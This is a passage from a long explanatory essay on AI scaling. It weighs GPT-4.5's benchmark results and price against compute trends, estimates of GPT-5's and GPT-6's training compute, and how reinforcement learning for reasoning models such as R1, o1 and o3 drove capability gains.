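The launch post compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions: correct | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA: false answers (lower is better) | 37.1% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
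| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

OpenAI ran o3-mini at its high reasoning setting for the last three tests, and did not state the setting for SimpleQA.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row. Its largest advantage over the reasoning model was in factual knowledge, where it got four times as many answers right. Reasoning at length can't recover a fact that the model never learned, and a small model has less room to store facts. Reasoning can help a model recall facts it did learn, since o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 47 percent on SimpleQA, 9 points higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o.

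GPT-4.5 gave fewer false answers on SimpleQA largely because it gave more correct ones, though OpenAI described the reduction in "hallucination" as a separate benefit. Its correct and false answers add up to 99.6 percent of the questions, so it almost never declined to answer, even when it had to guess. By the same arithmetic, o1 left about 9 percent unanswered.

The extra pretraining also helped in languages with little text online. On a professionally translated version of the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by less than 1 point in English but by 6 points in Yoruba. But o1 beat both models in all 15 languages, so a larger run was not the only way to improve these scores.

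o3-mini won easily on mathematics. The 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, had 30 problems across its two papers. o3-mini solved about 26 of them, GPT-4.5 solved 11 and GPT-4o about three. GPT-4.5's result was almost four times GPT-4o's, which would have looked like a large step if nobody had found another way to do better.

The coding results are less clear than the table suggests. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance software jobs, each with the price a client paid for it. GPT-4.5 completed 32.6 percent of them, GPT-4o 23.3 percent and o3-mini 10.8 percent. GPT-4.5 earned $186,125 of a possible $500,800, but $144,500 of that came from jobs that involved choosing the best of several technical proposals. It succeeded on 44 percent of those jobs and on 20 percent of the jobs that involved writing code. This suggests that scale had improved its ability to judge proposals more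 than its ability to program.

OpenAI's documents differ on whether GPT-4.5 had new capabilities. The launch post claimed that every new order of magnitude of compute brings "novel capabilities". The system card, published the same day, said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and added no new frontier capabilities beyond those of the reasoning models. OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" statement within hours. Both claims could be true if the launch post was comparing GPT-4.5 only with earlier models that don't reason at length. But the post names no task on which GPT-4o failed completely and GPT-4.5 succeeded, which is the standard for a new ability in the debate over emergence.

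### Price and withdrawal

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in his Interconnects review, *GPT-4.5*, that GPT-4 was also expensive at first, at $30 and $60, and that OpenAI had cut its prices roughly tenfold by the time of GPT-4o. On that precedent, GPT-4.5 would have become affordable too, but OpenAI withdrew it first.

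OpenAI had warned in the launch post that it might not keep offering the model to developers. On 14 April, less than seven weeks after the release, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer interface on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement, which cost $2 per million input tokens. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better "in key areas" and that the company wanted to focus on building future models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*. Paying customers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

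At least one developer disagreed that GPT-4.1 was a substitute for GPT-4.5. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, they reported that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on their own tests but was still far behind GPT-4.5.

### Whether the model was on trend

To find out whether pretraining had stopped working, an analyst needs to know how much improvement a tenfold increase should have brought. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimated this from Meta's Llama 3 models. The method has three steps:

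1. Take the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so tmychow assumed that its methods had barely changed and that differences in score came from differences in pretraining compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the score to compute.
3. Extend the curve to GPT-4.5's compute. tmychow estimated GPT-4's at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from reports about its size, its training text and its chips, and multiplied by ten.

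GPT-4.5 scored on or above the extended curves. A second version of the extrapolation started from GPT-4's own scores and counted better methods as well as more chips. It assumed that efficiency had improved fourfold a year for two years, or 16-fold. Combined with a tenfold increase in raw compute, that makes a 160-fold increase in effective compute. tmychow reports very similar results.

The largest model in the fit, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so tmychow was extending the curves only about 6.6-fold in compute. Uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute also makes little difference to its expected score. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI said that, across earlier models, ten times the compute had meant about 10 more points on GPQA. By that rule, a run with 22 times GPT-4's compute should have scored only about 3 points higher than a run with ten times.

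The assumption that Meta's methods barely changed is weaker. Meta made the two smallest models by cutting down a larger one and training the result partly on larger models' outputs, so they were better than their own compute would suggest. The last of the eight, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters but scored close to the 405-billion-parameter model after improved post-training. These higher scores for smaller models flatten the fitted curves, which lowers the score predicted for GPT-4.5 and makes the prediction easier to beat.

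OpenAI and Meta also trained their models differently. GPT-4.5 had a newer architecture and newer post-training, so its score could have fallen on Meta's curve even if extra pretraining had helped it less than it would have helped Meta's models. One reader of the post similarly objected that post-training had improved between generations and that nobody can separate out its effect without access to the base models.

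Other comparisons give different results. Sevilla noted that GPT-4.5 was about 20 points better than GPT-4o on GPQA and AIME, and was puzzled that people were unimpressed. The exact gain on GPQA was 17.8 points. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's compute implies that GPT-4.5 used 4 to 21 times as much. By Sevilla's rule, that increase should have brought a gain of 6 to 13 points, so GPT-4.5 beat the trend on GPQA.

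GPT-4.5 looks weaker on a broader set of benchmarks. In its list of very large models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. Epoch appears to have inferred this from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. If the run actually used ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 scored like an efficient model trained with less than a third of that compute. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as five, so this is weak evidence of a shortfall. Together, the comparisons support the view that GPT-4.5 was about on trend better than the view that it beat the trend, and they rule out the idea that the extra compute achieved nothing.

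### Why it disappointed anyway

Marcus called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" on the day it came out. In *Hot take*, he repeated that scaling was not a physical law and pointed out that the model still gave false answers and made stupid errors. However, no scaling law had predicted that these would disappear at ten times GPT-4's compute.

Criticism from people who expected scaling to work is more informative. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the popular name for Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI would have seen this as "a big disaster". He didn't report a test of his own, but the public scores are consistent with GPT-4.5 being worse at coding. Sonnet had solved about half of the SWE-bench problems months before GPT-4.5 came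 out.

thezvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, collected other early reactions. The forecaster Eli Lifland expected AGI later than before, because GPT-4.5 seemed little better than GPT-4o and cost 15 times as much. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mostly for other reasons, but said that the apparent slowdown in pretraining had influenced him. The economist Tyler Cowen liked the model more than almost anyone else he had read, and Altman said that users were emailing him to ask OpenAI never to withdraw it.

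People who liked GPT-4.5 mostly praised its writing and tact, which are hard to measure. OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57 to 63 percent of queries, compared with 70 percent for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Karpathy thought everything was about 20 percent better but found the improvement hard to illustrate with a single example. When he published pairs of answers to five prompts without saying which model wrote which, most voters preferred GPT-4o's answer on four of them. Lambert suspects that OpenAI had trained the latest GPT-4o on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, GPT-4o already had some of the benefit of the larger run, and comparing the two models understates that benefit.

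GPT-4.5 could follow the favourable trend and still disappoint. tmychow asked whether ten times the compute had brought the usual improvement, while Lifland and OpenAI's customers asked whether that improvement was worth the price. A tenfold increase was never going to bring an improvement as large as GPT-4's. Users had also seen two years of better GPT-4 versions, so they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and the reasoning models rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023.

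By then developers also had a cheaper way to improve a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training produce GPT-4.5, while $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training produce an equally good model overall. Epoch AI says these figures are rough and that the saving depends on the benchmark. The saving clearly did not apply on SimpleQA, where o3-mini did far worse than GPT-4o.

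Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, reached the same conclusion. He wrote that pretraining wasn't the best place to spend compute in 2025, but that it was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". tmychow expected pretraining to return because of cost. Developers have to train a model to reason in one field after another, and long chains of reasoning are expensive to run. A small model priced at $10 per million tokens costs 15 cents if it writes 15,000 tokens to solve a problem, the same as GPT-4.5 writing 1,000 tokens. If the small model needs more than 15,000, GPT-4.5 is cheaper, provided it can solve the problem.

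### Grok 3 and Behemoth

Two other companies attempted very large runs at about the same time:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2 × 10²⁵, preliminary | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10²⁶, if tenfold | 10 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, before it had finished training, and then postponed its release. Epoch AI says it did not clearly outperform rivals' best models. It was a poor test of scale, because the planned training run used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. By Sevilla's rule, that much extra compute would raise the GPQA score by less than 2 points.

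Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released ten days before GPT-4.5, was a much larger step. xAI trained it on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and it was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. thezvi thought xAI had got less from that compute than one would hope, and Marcus said the model had not fundamentally changed anything, but neither compared it with a trend. Grok 3 probably used about twice as much compute as GPT-4.5, and doubling compute should by itself produce a difference that few users would notice.

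xAI continued with Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was the largest training run known to Epoch AI at the time. Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, spending money where other companies had better algorithms. If he is right, Grok 4 is evidence that a large run can't make up for weaker methods. It does not show that a company with better methods would gain nothing from a run of the same size.

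## August 2025: the GPT-5 that was expected and the one released

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected it to come from the largest training run yet, but outside estimates suggest it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

### The size people expected

The forecaster Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that developers in 2023 improved models by making them bigger, so people assumed that GPT-5 would be a bigger GPT-4. OpenAI's convention of increasing compute a hundredfold for each whole-number version encouraged that assumption.

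| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the last whole-number GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 300 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | about 10 times |
| GPT-5, as expected | | 1 to 2 × 10²⁷ | 50 to 100 times |
| GPT-5, as released | August 2025 | no figure, but probably less than GPT-4.5 | probably under 10 times |

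Only GPT-3's compute figure comes from OpenAI, and GPT-2's is the roughest. Transformer describes 10²⁷ FLOP as a million times GPT-2's training run, which implies 10²¹ for GPT-2, but the 70-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that Toby Ord cites would make it more than four times that. Transformer's 10²⁷ for a GPT-5 on trend is also rounded, since 100 times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁷.

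A commenter on the prediction-market question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* reached a similar number another way. Epoch AI had estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and spending on compute for frontier models was doubling about every five months. The commenter expected GPT-5 four to seven months after Grok 3 and so estimated 0.8 to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the largest runs were not producing the best models. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, while most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

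OpenAI also had too few chips to spare. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips that developers train models on, at the start of 2025. He thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said that tying up half the company's chips for one run "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. At a third of their peak speed, 200,000 H100s would take almost six months to complete a run of that size. A hundredfold step over GPT-4 would need some 800,000 H100s to finish in about three months, the time GPT-4 reportedly took.

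The same arithmetic limits how often a hundredfold step can happen. A step every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. A step every three years requires about fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible. On that slower schedule, a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute was not due until 2026.

Altman had also said in advance that GPT-5 would be a different kind of product. The timeline *GPT-5*, on the website LifeArchitect, collects his statements from February 2025. He first said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belonged to the pretraining paradigm and that GPT-5 would use reinforcement learning. Ten days later he described GPT-5 as a system that would combine much of OpenAI's technology, including o3.

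### Epoch AI's case that GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that GPT-4.5 had "very likely" used more, though it gave no figure for GPT-5 and called the exact numbers uncertain.

Its main reason was that additional compute had become more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training is 1 percent of the total, tripling it adds only about 2 percent to total compute, while tripling pretraining almost triples the total.

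Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had too little time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or to keep post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Reasoning training needs many experiments and a large supply of good practice problems, and a bigger model takes longer to work through them. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been waiting for GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI took post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

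Altman gave a related reason. He said OpenAI could have made "another giant model", but it was short of chips to run it and would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. Epoch AI is less sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it (distillation).

GPT-5's price is consistent with a smaller model. OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens, a sixtieth of what it had charged for GPT-4.5. However, newer Nvidia systems can run large models much more cheaply, so the low price is only weak evidence that the model is small.

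A small model can also use a lot of training compute if it is trained on enough text. By the formula $C \approx 6ND$, a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token would need about 330 trillion tokens to match GPT-4.5's likely 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the world's usable public text. Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right unless GPT-5 was fairly large or had an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

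The conclusion applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training text, part of that model's compute arguably also counts toward GPT-5's.

### Whether GPT-6 reversed the trend

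Epoch AI expected the gains available from small increases in post-training compute to run out. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and doubling it would then take as much additional compute as another pretraining run. Because large new data centres were also opening, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that a shortage of good text or of practice environments for reinforcement learning could prevent this.

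The forecast came true a year later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave about the same number and said the GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

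Transformer had reported the forecast as a claim about pretraining compute, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that version. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* asked whether Astra was a newly pretrained model and how large it was. Brockman declined to discuss its internals, but said much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't give the size of each.

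OpenAI has published no FLOP figure for the run either. If each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at a third of that speed, 100,000 chips would need about 140 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 may therefore be roughly the size people had expected GPT-5 to be. Two successive 100-fold increases in compute from GPT-4 would have required 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### What OpenAI released

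GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. Subscribers to the most expensive plan also got GPT-5 pro, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5.

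GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 at the tasks that reasoning training helps with. It solved 74.9 percent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice GPT-4.5's 38.0 percent. If Epoch AI is right, it also used less training compute than GPT-4.5. On GPQA, GPT-5 pro scored 88.4 percent and GPT-4.5 scored 71.4 percent. However, o3 had already scored about as high as GPT-5 pro in December 2024.

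OpenAI put more weight on reliability and efficiency when it compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 thinking did better than o3 while writing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens. With web search on, its answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

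The launch post compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o and o3, but not with the original GPT-4. METR's time horizon allows that comparison. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

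METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR chose tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can grade, and it has found that models do worse on messier work.

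Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. These ratios imply that GPT-3 could handle tasks of about nine seconds and GPT-4 tasks of about five and a half minutes. The second increase was smaller but took less time. The horizon doubled about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both increases fit METR's long-term trend.

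Epoch AI also found large gains on ordinary benchmarks in both periods, but this is weaker evidence. It picked tests that were prominent at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, so a large improvement was likely. It could not use the same tests throughout, because by 2025 models had nearly perfect scores on most of the tests on which GPT-3 had any success.

### How observers read it

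Marcus saw GPT-5 as the end of scaling. He told the Financial Times that it had been the central icon of the whole attempt to reach AGI by scaling, "and it didn't work". His judgment doesn't hold for larger pretraining runs, because GPT-5 probably wasn't the product of one.

Critics could more convincingly point out that OpenAI hadn't built the larger model and, after more than two years and billions of dollars, had given the GPT-5 name to a smaller one. If OpenAI originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, it did try a larger run and decided that the result didn't deserve the name. But the result of a tenfold increase is weak evidence of what a hundredfold one would have brought.

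Other observers thought progress was on trend. METR (2025) said recent data suggested that AI's ability to carry out software tasks on its own might even be growing faster than the long-term trend. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On that view, a small step from o3 to GPT-5 was weak evidence of a slowdown.

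People who used GPT-5 in their own work were often less impressed. Wildeford described the early consensus as "an incremental improvement" and reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real difference in mathematical work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, found its performance middling across a range of tasks but praised its speed and low cost. First impressions were worse because the router malfunctioned at launch and many people judged GPT-5 by the fast model without trying the reasoning one.

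Both sides used the version number as a measure of scale, but others pointed out that it no longer was one. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of a few base models, and that the company keeps the links between them secret. The name of a release therefore doesn't reveal how much pretraining went into it. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the same improvements would have looked like a single large step.

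### Size, ability and date

| Forecast | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Size: about 10²⁷ FLOP (prediction-market commenter, 2025) | Probably less than GPT-4.5's 2 × 10²⁶ | Wrong, probably by a factor of five or more |
| Ability: a lot smarter than GPT-4 (Altman, 2024) | A 25 times longer time horizon | Right |
| Ability: a time horizon of about 2.75 hours (median forecasts on Manifold and LessWrong) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Slightly too high |
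| Date: as early as November 2023 (widespread expectation) | August 2025 | 21 months too early |
| Date: four to seven months after Grok 3 (the same commenter) | Almost six months | Right |

The commenter correctly predicted when GPT-5 would be released but was wrong about its size. People who expected a hundredfold run were right that GPT-5 would be far more capable than GPT-4, but OpenAI got most of the improvement without the larger run. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that such a run was necessary, and it doesn't show what the run would have achieved.

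## 2024 to 2026: how much came from reinforcement learning and inference compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first public models to use its alternative to a larger pretraining run. The full o1 followed in December and o3 in April 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with its weights and a paper on its training. OpenAI disclosed much less, so R1 gives the clearest view of the method.

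### How developers trained R1, o1 and o3

DeepSeek started with the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing the model any worked solutions. It called the result R1-Zero. This was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with one addition. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training code compared the reward for each attempt, $r_i$, with the rewards for all the attempts at that problem:

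$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training then made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If four of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

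At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. By the end it solved 71.0 percent, or 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Its answers also grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, although DeepSeek did not reward length. So the improvement came both from changes to the model's parameters and from the much larger amount of inference compute the trained model used on each problem.

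R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems.

OpenAI said only that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length. It published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute on both charts, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by about the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

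OpenAI reported using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that this took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4. If so, reinforcement learning had become a major use of compute within months of o1.

### What the new training added to similar base models

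GPT-4o and o3 are a natural comparison because their pretraining losses are almost the same. Kaplan published scores of 127 and 149 for them, which come from Anthropic's own version of the capability index. On the original index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8 and o3 147.1, a difference of 18 points instead of 22. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for the two models are far apart, so measurement error can't explain the gap between the models.

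Epoch AI's scores allow the same comparison for other developers:

| Earlier model | Later model | Gain in points | Evidence that pretraining was similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 128.8 | o1, 142.7 | 13.9 | Same loss |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 | Nearly the same loss |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | Same base model |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 | Same base model |
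| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 | Same model family |

The losses for the Claude models come from Anthropic's data, as oaoage reports. The gains vary widely, and many scores are uncertain by several points. Still, models that did not reason at length had been gaining about 6 points a year, and DeepSeek gained slightly more than that in the 25 days between releasing V3 and R1.

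GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 8.8 points above GPT-4o, after a pretraining run that probably used several times as much compute. o1 beat GPT-4o by a wider margin with no reduction in loss.

Long reasoning may explain only part of o3's 18-point gain over GPT-4o. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI probably built o3 on the same base model as GPT-4.1, which scores 137.5 without reasoning at length. If so, about half the gain came from whatever made GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o, and the other half came from o3's reasoning training and longer answers. The first half was probably due to better post-training, since the loss hardly changed.

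In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3, keeping the base model but using reinforcement learning techniques from R1, and the score rose by 4 points. Evidently, a model that answers without long reasoning can still gain some of the benefit of reasoning training. The later scores of "non-reasoning" models are therefore a poor measure of what pretraining alone could do.

### Whether progress sped up

If the new methods mattered as much as these pairs suggest, overall progress should have sped up once developers adopted them. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this with four measures:

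- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code.

Epoch AI built the mathematics index with a model that estimates ability and difficulty together:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

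Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Measuring ability this way puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different tests.

Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. To avoid favoring curves that only fit past data, the analysts fitted each one to early results, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases did not make progress look faster than it was.

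Progress clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the Capabilities Index, the best scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, WeirdML would be a useful control, because progress stayed steady where the new training was least relevant. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could have gone undetected. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the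 answers, so they can't show whether progress sped up as much on tasks like writing a legal argument or managing a project.

The timing of the speedup also matches the release of o1-preview only loosely. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, dated the change on Epoch's index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It dated a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon, of 40 percent, to October. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the pace on the index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The April date might be an artefact, because fitting two connected lines to scores that jump in September can place the bend several months too early. Or developers may have begun to improve post-training before o1.

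Differences between companies strengthen the case for reinforcement learning. The blogger nost, posting in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If a general change such as better chips were responsible, both companies should have sped up together. Nost suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Anthropic might instead have sped up because coding agents had begun to help its researchers, but that can't explain OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

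OpenAI's loss series fits the same account. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from it that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. The series should be read with caution because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the period and measured the loss on a small amount of text. A flat loss also hides some progress in pretraining, because a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a cheaper model.

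### Progress at the same perplexity

OpenAI's figures describe one company, and outsiders cannot examine its base models. Ivanov therefore measured the perplexity of openly available base models and fitted this equation to the 19 reasoning models built on them:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

ECI is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient $c$ is the improvement per year among models whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated $c$ at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so $c$ is 52 percent of that rate, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

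The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which newer models are trained on more heavily. Ivanov got about the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other material, so the choice of text seems to matter little for open models.

The 52 percent estimate leaves out the initial jump that R1 made over V3, because all 19 models already reasoned at length. It also covers only 18 months. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, and restricting the data to one developer can change it considerably.

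Release date stands in for everything that improved apart from perplexity. This includes reinforcement learning and longer answers, but also the choice of training text, which can make two base models with equal perplexity differ in ability. Some of the 6.9 points could therefore have come from pretraining. Even so, the estimate suggests that open developers were improving their base models and their post-training at the same time, whereas OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came mostly from post-training.

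### What the gains cost

Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep supplying gains like these. His first argument is that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. At a loss of 0.9, a token carries about 1.3 bits of information that the model had not predicted. In reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward, the model gets one result at the end of the whole answer. If it succeeds with probability $p$, that result carries

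$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is one half, and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1 percent. With R1-Zero's 9,000-token answers, pretraining provides about 12,000 times as much information per token. A task that takes a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit for each one.

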